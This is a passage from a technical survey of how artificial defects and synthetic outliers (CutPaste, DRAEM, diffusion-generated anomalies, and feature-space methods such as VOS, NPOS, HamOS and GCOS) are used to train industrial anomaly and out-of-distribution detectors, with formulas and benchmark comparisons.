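Defects are also small. A scratch 100 pixels long and 10 pixels wide covers about 0.1% of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph. Li and colleagues shrank the photographs to 256 by 256 and used a ResNet-18, which turns each image into an 8 by 8 grid of feature vectors and averages them. If the scratch alters only one of the 64 vectors, the average barely changes. The cut-and-paste network averages in the same way, but its training task requires features that respond strongly to a local break in the pattern. Scale seems to matter, because Sohn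 and colleagues had reached 86.3% on MVTec AD by predicting the rotations of small patches instead of whole images.

Some products also have no upright position. The screws in MVTec AD lie at various angles, and rotation prediction scored 35.8% on them, well below chance. It scored 29.7% on carpet but 99.1% on toothbrushes. Orientation doesn't explain every result, though. The bottles look round when photographed from above, yet rotation prediction scored 95.0% on them.

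### Pasting patches

CutPaste makes a defect in three steps:

1. Cut a small rectangle of random size and proportions from a normal image.
2. Optionally, rotate the patch or change its colors.
3. Paste it back into the image at a random position.

A classifier $g$ then learns to tell normal images $x$ from altered ones $\text{CP}(x)$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{CE}(g(x), 0) + \text{CE}(g(\text{CP}(x)), 1)\big],$$

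where CE is the cross-entropy loss. Detection is a separate stage, as in DROC. Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the encoder's outputs $f(x)$ for the normal training images, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The anomaly score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu),$$

which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average normal image. The artificial defects therefore shape the encoder, but the detector itself models only flawless products. Li and colleagues chose a Gaussian over kernel density estimation because MVTec AD has only 60 to 391 training images per category.

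What fills the altered rectangle makes a large difference:

| Content of the rectangle | AUROC on MVTec AD |
|---|---|
| Gray | 71.3% |
| Average color | 73.9% |
| Random color | 76.1% |
| The original content with its colors changed | 77.8% |
| A patch from elsewhere in the image | 90.9% |

A network can spot a gray rectangle without learning anything about the product, but to spot a pasted patch, which contains only normal material in the wrong place, it has to learn how the parts fit together.

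The best shape depends on the defect. Long, thin, scar-like patches scored 93.5% on average. They did much better than ordinary rectangles on screws (83.7% against 54.4%) but worse on cables (78.8% against 87.1%). When Li and colleagues trained a three-way classifier to separate normal images, rectangles and scars, the mean rose to 95.2%. Putting both kinds of patch in one class gave 94.3%. DROC, the contrastive method with rotated copies, had scored 86.5% on the same benchmark.

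Pasted patches don't look much like real damage. Li and colleagues plotted the three-way network's features in two dimensions and found that the artificial and real defects hardly overlapped, although both were separate from the normal images. They concluded that CutPaste simulates defects imperfectly, but that a network trained to find irregularities can generalize to defects it has never seen. In another test, they placed squares, hearts and handwritten digits on normal images, and the detector reached 98.3%. This test is weaker evidence of generalization because those shapes have sharp edges, like the training patches.

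### Removing the seam

A network can easily recognize a pasted patch by its edge. *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (2021) warns that overfitting to such edges can limit generalization, especially in medicine, where many anomalies have no sharp boundary. In *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021), Schlüter, Tan and colleagues removed the seam with Poisson image editing, which blends part of one picture into another. Their method is usually abbreviated NSA, as is the unrelated No Shifted Augmentations.

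Poisson editing copies the differences between neighboring pixels instead of their values. Let $g$ be the source image, $f^*$ the destination image and $\Omega$ the region to fill. The blended content $f$ solves

$$\min_f \iint_\Omega |\nabla f - \nabla g|^2 \quad\text{with } f = f^* \text{ on the boundary of } \Omega.$$

Suppose a row of five source pixels has brightness 40, 40, 60, 40, 40, like a bright thread on dark cloth, and the destination has brightness 100. Plain pasting leaves a seam at each end, where the brightness jumps between 100 and 40. Poisson editing removes the seams and keeps the thread by setting the end pixels to 100 and preserving the differences between neighboring source pixels, which gives 100, 100, 120, 100, 100.

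Schlüter and colleagues take a patch from one normal image, resize it and blend it into another normal image at a different position. The patch's width is 6% of the image width plus a random amount that averages 20%, within limits set for each product, so most patches are small but a few are large. They reject patches that contain too little of the product or would float in the background. After the first patch, they use a series of coin flips to decide how many more to add.

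An encoder-decoder network, trained from scratch, learns to mark the altered pixels, and its average output over the image is the anomaly score. Because blending can leave some pixels almost unchanged, the training label for each pixel depends on how much its brightness changed. These graded labels gave an AUROC of 97.2% on MVTec AD, compared with 95.9% for labels that recorded only whether a pixel had changed.

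Schlüter and colleagues then trained the same network on other kinds of artificial defect:

| Artificial defects | AUROC on MVTec AD |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of two images' patches at the same position | 81.9% |
| CutPaste | 84.5% |
| Poisson blending at the same position | 88.9% |
| Natural Synthetic Anomalies, yes-or-no labels | 95.9% |
| Natural Synthetic Anomalies, graded labels | 97.2% |

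Blending helps only if the patch is also pasted at a different position. Photographs of the same product often line up, so swapping patches at the same position may replace one flawless piece of a capsule with another. Schlüter and colleagues note that the resulting change can be subtle enough to be normal variation, in which case the defect label is wrong.

CutPaste scored lower here than the 90.9% it reached in Li and colleagues' own method. One likely reason is that the segmentation network's output is itself the anomaly score, so a network that has learned to find seams is of little use on a real defect without one. Li and colleagues use the trained features only to model normal images, which may make the seam less harmful.

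The gap was much wider on chest X-rays. At separating healthy from diseased patients, the CutPaste version scored 59.8% for men and 56.2% for women, while Natural Synthetic Anomalies scored about 93% for both. The network still did not identify disease the way a radiologist would. On an image of an enlarged heart, it marked only the parts that extended beyond a normal heart's outline, and on another image it responded more to medical tubes than to the disease. On MVTec AD, it sometimes missed very small defects in capsules, screws and wood.

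### Noise-shaped masks

Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, argued that artificial defects needn't look like real ones as long as they fall just outside the normal distribution. Their method, usually written DRAEM, replaces rectangles with irregular blobs. It generates Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that resembles clouds, and keeps the areas above a random threshold as a mask $M$. It fills the mask with a randomly altered photograph $A$ from the texture collection DTD. If $I$ is the normal image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, the damaged image is

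$$I_a = (1-M)\odot I + (1-\beta)\,M\odot I + \beta\,M\odot A.$$

The opacity $\beta$ varies at random between 0.1 and 1. At 0.1, the defect is a faint stain, and at 1 the texture replaces the product's surface.

To keep the detector from memorizing these textures, DRAEM uses two networks. The first learns to restore the original image from the damaged one. The second receives the damaged and restored images and learns to mark where the defect was. At test time, the first network should repair a scratch even if training included none like it, and the second should detect the repair. The anomaly score is the highest value in the second network's output after smoothing.

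DRAEM reached an AUROC of 98.0% on MVTec AD, slightly above Natural Synthetic Anomalies, but it uses outside photographs and almost nine times as many parameters. Schlüter and colleagues questioned DRAEM's claim that realism doesn't matter, pointing to its own ablation, in which filling the masks with plain colors instead of textures lowered pixel-level average precision from 68.4% to 56.5%. Average precision measures, across all thresholds, what share of the flagged pixels are really defective. The varied textures helped, but they came from photographs of unrelated surfaces, which aren't realistic defects, so the benefit may come from variety. Without the restoring network, DRAEM's image-level AUROC was 93.9%, below that of Natural Synthetic Anomalies.

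Missing parts are hard for DRAEM to detect. When a transistor's cut-off lead is missing, the image shows the background behind it, and background is normal elsewhere in the image. DRAEM marked only a small part of such a gap and scored 93.1% on transistors.

It can still overfit to its textures. In *DSR* (2022), the same group altered a network's internal features instead of the pixels, which makes the defects' appearance harder to memorize, and found that this restored bent or deformed products better. Perlin-noise masks are still popular, however. *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) simulates defects as DRAEM does, and *GRD-Net* (2026) also uses Perlin noise.

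### Diffusion models trained on flawless products

Diffusion models can fill the mask with a distorted version of the product itself. Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2024), in *RealNet*, train a diffusion model on normal images and then disturb the generation process. Each step of ordinary generation computes a mean image $\mu_\theta$ from the current image $x_t$ and adds random noise with variance $\Sigma_\theta$. Their method, strength-controllable diffusion, increases that variance:

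$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\ (1+s)\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\big).$$

When the strength $s$ is 0, the model generates normal images. At 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise in each step is about 5% larger than usual, and at 0.2 it is about 10% larger. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so these small disturbances can add up to altered structures, odd textures or signs of aging. Higher strengths mainly make the image noisier and less believable.

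Zhang and colleagues used strengths between 0.1 and 0.2 to generate 10,000 images for each of 36 product categories. They published the 360,000 images as the Synthetic Industrial Anomaly Dataset, or SIA. To make a training example, they cut a noise-shaped area out of an SIA image and blended it into a normal photograph with DRAEM's formula, at an opacity between 0.5 and 1. They restricted the mask to the product so that no defect appeared on the background. The method needs no real defects, though the diffusion model starts from weights trained on ImageNet. Generating 10,000 images took six hours on one consumer graphics card.

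The RealNet detector resembles DRAEM but works on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It learns to turn the features of a damaged image back into those of the original, and a small network converts the remaining differences into a map of the defect. Zhang and colleagues trained this detector on four kinds of artificial defect. They measured how closely each kind resembled real defects using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images in a network's feature space. A lower FID means a closer match. MPDD, the second benchmark in the table, contains metal parts photographed at different angles against uneven backgrounds.

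| Source of the defects | FID on MVTec AD | AUROC, MVTec AD textures | AUROC, MVTec AD objects | AUROC, all of MVTec AD | AUROC, MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 60.4 | 99.80% | 99.57% | 99.65% | 96.35% |
| DTD textures | 120.5 | 99.93% | 99.31% | 99.52% | 93.47% |
| Natural Synthetic Anomalies | 68.8 | 99.49% | 99.28% | 99.35% | not tested |
| CutPaste | 77.3 | 99.61% | 98.29% | 98.73% | 90.14% |

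On MVTec AD, the detector's scores with the four sources are within one percentage point of each other. With $s = 0$, when the blended material comes from generated images of normal products, the detector scored 99.35%, so the diffusion model's distortions added only 0.3 points. The source matters much more on MPDD, where SIA scored 95.0% and CutPaste 66.4% for one part, a black bracket.

Resemblance to real defects doesn't predict the detection ranking. DTD textures have twice the FID of SIA, yet they came second in detection and did best on the texture categories. Zhang and colleagues explain that real textures imitate common surface faults such as discoloration, oil and glue, while SIA is better at structural damage.

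The choice of detector can also matter more than the choice of defects. On VisA, switching from DRAEM to RealNet with the same kind of DTD defects raised the score from 88.7% to 96.3%, and then switching to SIA defects raised it to 97.8%. Pretrained features may reduce the harm from visible seams. CutPaste trailed Natural Synthetic Anomalies by 0.6 points in RealNet, which uses pretrained features, but by more than 11 in the network that Schlüter and colleagues trained from scratch.

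### Generators that use real defects

CutPaste, Natural Synthetic Anomalies, DRAEM and strength-controllable diffusion all work without real defects, but many recent generators need some. A factory that has photographs of its typical scratches can train a network to find more scratches, but success at that is little evidence that the network would catch a kind of damage nobody has photographed.

*ExDD* (Aqeel, Leonardi and Setti, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, to repaint part of a normal image to match a written description. The two prompts were "copper metal scratches" and "white marks on the wall". The outlines of the repainted areas come from real defects in KSDD2, a dataset of industrial surfaces, and the detector also uses KSDD2's 246 defective training images directly.

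ExDD extends PatchCore's memory bank of normal patches with a second bank of defective ones, both real and generated. If $s_N$ is a test patch's weighted distance from the normal bank and $s_P$ its weighted distance from the defect bank, the score is

$$s_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{s_N}{s_P + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A familiar scratch with $s_N = 6$ and $s_P = 2$ scores 3. A new kind of damage that is just as far from normal but also far from every stored defect, with $s_P = 6$, scores only 1. The ratio therefore favors defects that resemble earlier ones.

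ExDD reached an AUROC of 93.1% on KSDD2 without generated images, and 93.4%, 94.2% and 93.5% with 50, 100 and 150 of them. The gain is small and mostly disappears at 150, so some of it may be chance. PatchCore, which uses only normal images, scored 91.2% on the same data, while DSR scored 87.2% and DRAEM 77.8%. DRAEM's simulated defects, which worked well on MVTec AD, evidently transferred poorly to these surfaces.

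Other methods train the generator itself on a few real defects. *AnomalyDiffusion* (2023) compares its output with other sources by training the same segmentation network, a U-Net, on each. DFMGAN, an older type of image generator, also learns from real defects, whereas DRAEM's defects need none. The image-level AUROCs for some MVTec AD categories were:

| Category | DRAEM's defects | DFMGAN | AnomalyDiffusion |
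|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelnut | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Grid | 99.8% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Carpet | 95.3% | 67.9% | 96.7% |
| Capsule | 93.2% | 92.8% | 99.7% |
| Cable | 72.1% | 95.9% | 100% |

Real examples helped most with cables, whose defects include missing and swapped wires, because a patch of foreign texture imitates those poorly. On hazelnuts and grids, DRAEM's simple defects did at least as well as AnomalyDiffusion's. DFMGAN had access to real defects but still scored low on grids and carpet, so real examples don't guarantee useful imitations.

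*Dual-Interrelated Diffusion Model for Few-Shot Anomaly Image Generation* (2024) introduced DualAnoDiff to make generated defects more varied and blend them better into the product. It links two diffusion models, one that generates the whole image and one that generates only the defect. It also gives the models information about the background and the product's shape, because generators trained on only a few images tend to produce distorted or blurry results.

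*REDiff-AD* (Tsai, Chang and Ding, 2026) creates defects without training a generator. It places a real defect, with a mask marking its outline, to the left of a normal image, then hides a small region of the normal image, chosen automatically within the product's outline. FLUX.1 Fill, an existing model for completing pictures, fills the hidden region using the real defect as its example.

Left alone, the model tends to copy the defect's shape. FLUX.1 Fill uses attention, a mechanism by which each part of an image retrieves information from other parts. Each part has a "key", which determines how strongly others draw on it, and a "value", which holds the content they receive. REDiff-AD changes only the keys $K_R$ of the reference defect:

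$$\tilde K_R = K_R - \eta\, e e^\top K_R.$$

Here $e$ is the defect's mask as a vector, centered on zero and scaled to length 1, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Subtracting this component weakens the influence of the defect's outline, while the unchanged values preserve its color and texture. A second adjustment monitors the attention during generation and strengthens the guidance from the reference when a small defect isn't forming. The attention also shows roughly where the new defect is, and REDiff-AD refines that estimate into a mask using edges and colors.

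Tsai and colleagues compared five generators on MVTec AD. They gave the generators a third of the real examples of each defect type and tested on the rest. Each generator produced 250 images per defect type. TF-IDG and O2MAG are two other methods that copy a real defect without retraining a diffusion model. In the table, KID (kernel inception distance) is another measure of how far generated defects are from real ones, and lower is better. Accuracy is for a classifier trained to name the defect type, and average precision is for a U-Net trained to find defects.

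| Generator | KID | Classification accuracy | Average precision, images | Average precision, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyDiffusion | 101.9 | 59.2% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| DualAnoDiff | 114.7 | 61.7% | 97.2% | 77.5% |
| TF-IDG | 32.4 | 66.4% | 98.6% | 75.4% |
| O2MAG | 47.6 | 73.5% | 98.6% | 76.6% |
| REDiff-AD | 31.1 | 70.8% | 99.4% | 77.8% |

Realism is again a poor guide to usefulness. AnomalyDiffusion's images were more than three times as far from real defects as REDiff-AD's, yet the network trained on them was the best at locating defects. The high image-level figures may also mislead, because average precision can be high even when detection is poor. In the AnomalyDiffusion paper's comparison, one source of carpet defects had an average precision of 84.3% but an AUROC of 57.7%. Tsai and colleagues didn't include a detector trained only on normal images, so their results don't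 show how much the generated defects add.

In the pictures, AnomalyDiffusion and DualAnoDiff, which need training, can visibly distort the product, particularly its texture. TF-IDG and O2MAG sometimes put the defect outside the product, as on the metal nut. Both methods need a mask for the new defect, and Tsai and colleagues supplied masks generated by AnomalyDiffusion, which may partly explain the misplacement. REDiff-AD did much worse than DualAnoDiff on toothbrushes, with a pixel-level average precision of 43.5% compared with 80.3%.

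REDiff-AD needs a small number of real defects. Each generated image requires a real defect and its mask, and Tsai and colleagues used 30 defect samples to decide which of the model's 57 attention layers to read for the masks. They also tried replacing the real defect with an everyday picture, for hazelnuts only. Image-level average precision fell from 99.7% to 95.5%, and pixel-level average precision fell from 91.6% to 66.1%. For hazelnuts at least, the real defect helped mainly with locating the damage.

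### Why few artificial defects reach a contrastive loss

Most of these methods use their artificial defects to train a classifier or a segmentation network, which marks defective pixels. CutPaste trains a classifier, Natural Synthetic Anomalies and DRAEM train segmentation networks, and Tsai and colleagues train both. ExDD instead stores its defects in a memory bank.

Segmentation suits artificial defects because the program that creates a defect usually records which pixels it changed, which gives the network a label for every pixel without manual labelling. NT-Xent and SupCon usually compare one vector per image, which a small scratch may hardly affect, and they don't use the mask of changed pixels. FIRM, which Lunardi and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of the few contrastive methods to use artificial defects as negatives.

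## Generated images close to the normal data (2021–2026)

A contrastive loss that compares one vector per image suits whole generated images better than small defects. In 2021, Yu and Chiu, in *Boosting Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection via Contrasting Synthetic Images*, added generated images to CSI, the contrastive method that uses rotated copies as negatives. Their generator, a kind of autoencoder, learns only from the normal images. If $X$ is a batch of real images and $\tilde X$ a batch of generated ones, every fifth batch also trains the encoder on

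$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}}(X \cup \tilde X).$$

Yu and Chiu wanted the generated images to resemble normal ones and enrich the training set, not to serve as outliers. But their loss treats them both as negatives and as normal data. The contrastive part pushes a real dog image away from a generated one, as it does any two dog images, while the rotation classifier puts both in the same class. Mean AUROC rose from 94.3% to 95.1% on one-class CIFAR-10, from 89.6% to 90.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.6% to 93.0% on ImageNet-30. The experiments don't separate the benefit of extra normal data from that of extra negatives.

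### Anomalies from the most similar class

Most anomalies in these tests have little in common with the normal class. Mirzaei, Salehi and colleagues (2022) devised a harder test in *Fake It Till You Make It*. They trained each detector on one CIFAR-10 class, as usual, but took the anomalies from the most similar CIFAR-100 class. A detector trained on cats might then have to reject tigers or lions instead of cars.

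PANDA, which fine-tunes a pretrained encoder, fell from 96.2% on the ordinary test to 76.8% on the near-distribution test. CSI lost almost as much, and rotation plus translation did considerably worse than either. Mirzae and colleagues identified the most similar class by its low AUROC, so the test is close to a worst case among 100 classes rather than a measure of average performance on similar objects.

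Their remedy creates outliers with a diffusion model that hasn't finished training:

1. Train a diffusion model on the normal images and stop while its samples are still imperfect. These samples are the outliers.
2. Add a two-way classification layer to a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Fine-tune the network to separate normal images from generated ones, keeping its first six layers fixed.
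3. Store the fine-tuned embeddings of the normal images. The anomaly score of a test image is the sum of its squared distances to the $k$ nearest of them.

The method needs no class labels. The stopping point controls how far the outliers are from the normal data, as measured by the FID between the two sets of images. Mirzaei and colleagues stopped at an FID of about 40 for small images and about 200 for larger ones. The training loss is binary classification, not a contrastive loss, so it has no term that pushes normal images apart.

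On the near-distribution test, the method reached 90.0%. The best earlier detector, Transformaly, which also uses a pretrained vision transformer, scored 82.3%. The gain was smaller on four datasets with naturally similar classes:

| Normal and anomalous classes | Best earlier detector | Early-stopped diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| Car models | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| White blood cells | 87.4% | 91.2% |
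| Weather conditions | 94.3% | 97.0% |

It reached only 86.4% on MVTec AD, while PatchCore, which compares image patches, scored 99.6%. Generating whole images is evidently a poor way to learn to detect small defects.

Much of the gain on similar classes came from the outliers rather than the network. Without fine-tuning, the same vision transformer scored 65.5% on the near-distribution test. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of four other networks by 10 to 36 points.

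### Why stop a diffusion model and not a GAN?

Mirzae and colleagues justify their choice of generator with an argument about training losses. Let $q$ be the distribution of normal images and $p_\theta$ the distribution of the model's samples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = D(q\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(q),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the normal data, which the model can't change. Training a diffusion model minimizes an upper bound on the left-hand side. If the bound is tight, the divergence shrinks as training proceeds, and a model stopped near the end should produce images near the normal data.

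A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. In theory, the generator's loss measures the distance between the distributions of generated and real images, but only if the discriminator is the best possible at every step. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, and image quality goes up and down. When Mirzae and colleagues tracked the realism and variety of generated images, both measures rose steadily for the diffusion model and fluctuated or declined for GANs.

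The argument explains why early stopping is more predictable with diffusion models, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee useful outliers. A generator that produced perfect dogs half the time and colored static the other half would have a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. None of its images would be useful, because the dogs are normal and the static is too easy to tell from real dogs. Experiments are needed to find out whether an unfinished model produces something like a fox or just a blurry dog.

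### Outliers that are normal, and outliers that are obviously fake

A generated image can fail as an outlier by being too good. Mirzae and colleagues stopped the diffusion model at different points and repeated both CIFAR-10 tests:

| FID when training stopped | Ordinary test | Near-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Above 300 | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7% | 87.1% |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1% | 90.0% |
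| Below 20 | 92.6% | 68.2% |

When the generated images had an FID below 20, fine-tuning added less than three points to the pretrained network's score on either test. At that stage, many of the "outliers" are normal images with the wrong label. In the framework Steinwart and colleagues proposed in 2005, the normal and reference distributions are then nearly the same, so there is almost no boundary to learn. Mirzae and colleagues call the method robust to the stopping point within a reasonable range of FID, but a user who has no anomalies to test on can't run this experiment to find where that range ends.

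Mislabeled outliers also occur when a model repaints part of a photograph. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used Stable Diffusion to replace cars and other road users with objects that don't belong on a street. In 1,307 cases, the model replaced a car with another car. To catch these errors, they had a second network search the image for both objects by name, such as "penguin" and "car", and restored the original photograph wherever it found a car. This raised the average precision for detecting cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. The check requires names for both the normal object and the intended outlier.

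The opposite failure is an image with artifacts, such as distorted shapes or unnatural textures. A network can recognize these without learning anything about dogs, just as it can recognize a pasted patch by its edge. Mirzae and colleagues compared several generators using the same pretrained network. The variational autoencoder (VAE) in the table is an older, often less accurate type of generator, and the two StyleGAN models are GANs.

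| Source of outliers | CIFAR-10 | Weather | White blood cells | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| VAE | 93.8% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 68.8% |
| StyleGAN-ADA | 97.8% | 82.4% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 96.5% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.2% |
| Early-stopped diffusion | 99.1% | 97.0% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

Every generator helped on CIFAR-10. On the weather photographs and MVTec AD, every generator except the diffusion model made detection worse than it was with no outliers. Mirzae and colleagues suggest that artifacts and a lack of variety caused this, though they didn't test the two causes separately.

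Diffusion models also leave traces in their images, so the detector may have learned to recognize generated images. Its score of 95.1% when StyleGAN-ADA images were the anomalies, 12 points above the best earlier method, fits that explanation. But the anomalies in the near-distribution test are real photographs, and a detector that relied only on such traces would not have reached 90.0% on them.

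### Outliers made of features

Some methods avoid pixel artifacts by generating an outlier's features instead of an image. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the feature space of an ordinary classifier. It models the features of each class $k$ as a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, so it needs class labels. It then draws 10,000 samples from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. The number of samples determines how far the outlier tends to lie from the class mean.

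These outliers are closer to the normal data than you might expect of one-in-10,000 samples. If the features have 128 dimensions and really are Gaussian, a typical normal sample has a Mahalanobis distance of about 11.3 from its class mean. The least likely of 10,000 samples has a distance of about 14, only a quarter more.

VOS passes each outlier through the classifier's last layer and computes its energy, $E(z) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}$, where $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Energy is low when at least one logit is high. A small network $\phi$ then learns to separate outliers $v$ from normal features $z$ by their energy:

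$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(z))})\big].$$

Du and colleagues mainly tested VOS on object detection, in which a network finds objects in a picture and names them. With 20 everyday kinds of object as the normal data, they compared several sources of outliers:

| Source of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Blends of two normal objects | 61.2% to 64.0% |
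| Normal features with added noise | 68.0% |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7% |
| Features of pure Gaussian noise | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.2% |

VOS performed almost as well as using real photographs as outliers, but it beat pure noise by less than three points. Even crude outliers can be useful in feature space, perhaps because the encoder has already reduced each image to a few meaningful features.

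Because these outliers never pass through the encoder, the network learns to classify objects it has found, but not to find unfamiliar ones. When Ilyas and colleagues trained VOS on street scenes and tested it on photographs of road obstacles, it found 16 of 557 obstacles. A detector trained on their repainted photographs found 474.

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that each class is Gaussian. NPOS selects normal training images whose $k$-th nearest neighbor is unusually far away, since these probably lie at the edge of the data. It creates candidate outliers by adding Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the embeddings of these images, and for each edge point it keeps the candidate farthest from the normal data. The sampling needs no labels, but the loss that makes each class compact does.

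Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, using 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100) as the normal data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, VOS also accepted 19.2% of the OOD images, and NPOS accepted 5.8%. Adding NPOS's compactness loss to VOS lowered its rate to 15.1%, so most of the improvement came from the new sampling method. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, however, NPOS and the improved VOS had almost identical AUROCs, at 91.2%.

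The noise level $\sigma^2$ controls the distance, but Tao and colleagues found that very large values made detection worse, which they attribute to overlap with the normal data. A big enough step away from one class can end inside another. *OVOR* (2024) also warns that NPOS can produce points among the training samples. Keeping the farthest candidate doesn't prevent this, because even that one may not be far enough.

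HamOS starts from the gaps between classes instead. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take two neighboring classes $u$ and $v$ and begin at the midpoint between them on the sphere of embeddings. From there, a random walk produces a chain of outliers that favors points with a high value of

$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|z-z_{u(k)}\| + \|z-z_{v(k)}\|\big),$$

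where $z_{u(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbor of $z$ in class $u$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method, gives the current point a random push and follows its path for several small steps, as if it were a ball rolling over a landscape. This moves it farther than ordinary random steps would and makes the outliers more varied.

Suppose the two classes are at 0° and 60° on a circle. The chain starts at 30°, where $P$ is 0.52, and might move to 120°, where $P$ is 1.37. But if a third class is at 120°, that point is normal. HamOS therefore estimates how likely each new point is under every class and rejects it if it is much more likely than the starting point. This directly guards against outliers that are too close to the normal data, but the method needs class labels and at least two classes.

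Li and Zhang train the encoder with CIDER, a contrastive loss that uses class labels. The outliers don't enter that loss as negatives. A separate term is meant to lower the probability of assigning them to any class, although in the published formula those probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all fall at once. The AUROCs, averaged over several OOD datasets, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
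|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 93.7% | 73.5% | 81.6% |
| CIDER, without outliers | 95.8% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| VOS | 91.4% | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| NPOS | 96.6% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| HamOS | 97.1% | 83.6% | 88.6% |

The fairest comparison is with CIDER, which HamOS beats by 1.4, 1.9 and 3.7 points. Part of that gain may come from the ordinary classification loss that HamOS also uses. NPOS did worse than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so feature-space outliers don't reliably improve on a good contrastive loss.

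### Turning features back into pictures

A person can't tell whether a feature vector is a plausible outlier by looking at it. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which samples outliers as features and then uses Stable Diffusion to turn them into photorealistic images.

Stable Diffusion represents each word of a prompt as a vector. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder so that pictures of hens, for example, lie near the vector for "hen". With $\mathcal{T}(y)$ as the vector for class name $y$, $z$ as the image's embedding scaled to length 1, and $t$ as the temperature, the loss is

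$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathcal{T}(y)\cdot z/t)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{T}(y_j)\cdot z/t)}.$$

The method then samples a point near the edge of the hen class, as NPOS does, and puts it in the prompt in place of the word "hen". The resulting picture shows something that is related to a hen but has no name. Its distance from the normal data again depends on the amount of noise. A classifier learns to separate these pictures from the normal ones with the same kind of energy loss as VOS. The method needs both class labels and class names.

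With ImageNet-100 as the normal data, Dream-OOD reached an AUROC of 92.0%, compared with 90.0% for VOS, 89.0% for NPOS and only 67.0% for images from a GAN. But ReAct, which limits unusually strong activations in a trained classifier and uses no outliers, reached 91.6%. Dream-OOD's advantage over ReAct was therefore only 0.4 percentage points, even though it generates its outliers with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned images.

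### Measuring the distance with held-out images

VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD control how far outliers are from the normal data through a setting whose effect depends on the data. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) set this distance by comparison with normal images held out from training. Their method, GCOS, also works on features and uses class labels.

GCOS first finds the directions in which the features of a class vary most, and sets aside those that together explain at least 90% of the variance. It uses the remaining directions, in which normal images hardly differ. From the class mean $\mu$, it moves a distance $\alpha$ along such a direction $v$:

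$$z_{\text{ood}} = \mu + \alpha v.$$

If normal features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a point that lies three standard deviations from the mean is 30 units away in the first direction but only 0.3 in the second. Moving that far in the second direction produces outliers that are close to the normal data.

To choose $\alpha$, GCOS computes the Mahalanobis distances of the held-out normal images and finds their 95th and 99th percentiles. It then picks $\alpha$ at random between the values at which the outlier would reach these two distances. This range avoids trivial outliers and adapts to each class. Some overlap with the normal data remains, because 4% of the held-out normal images lie in the same range.

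The loss compares an outlier's score $S$ with that of a normal image $z$:

$$\max\big(0,\; S(z) - S(z_{\text{ood}}) + m\big).$$

The score is based on energy, and the loss reaches zero when the outlier's score is higher by at least the margin $m$. Karzanov and Detyniecki call this a contrastive objective, but unlike NT-Xent it compares scores rather than embeddings.

The method was tested on anomalies from the same domain as the normal data: handwritten digits in the wrong colors, unfamiliar dog breeds, the defects in MVTec AD, and eye diseases absent from the training data. NCIS extends Dream-OOD with a more flexible model of the normal features.

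| Method | Colored digits | Dog breeds | MVTec AD | Eye diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

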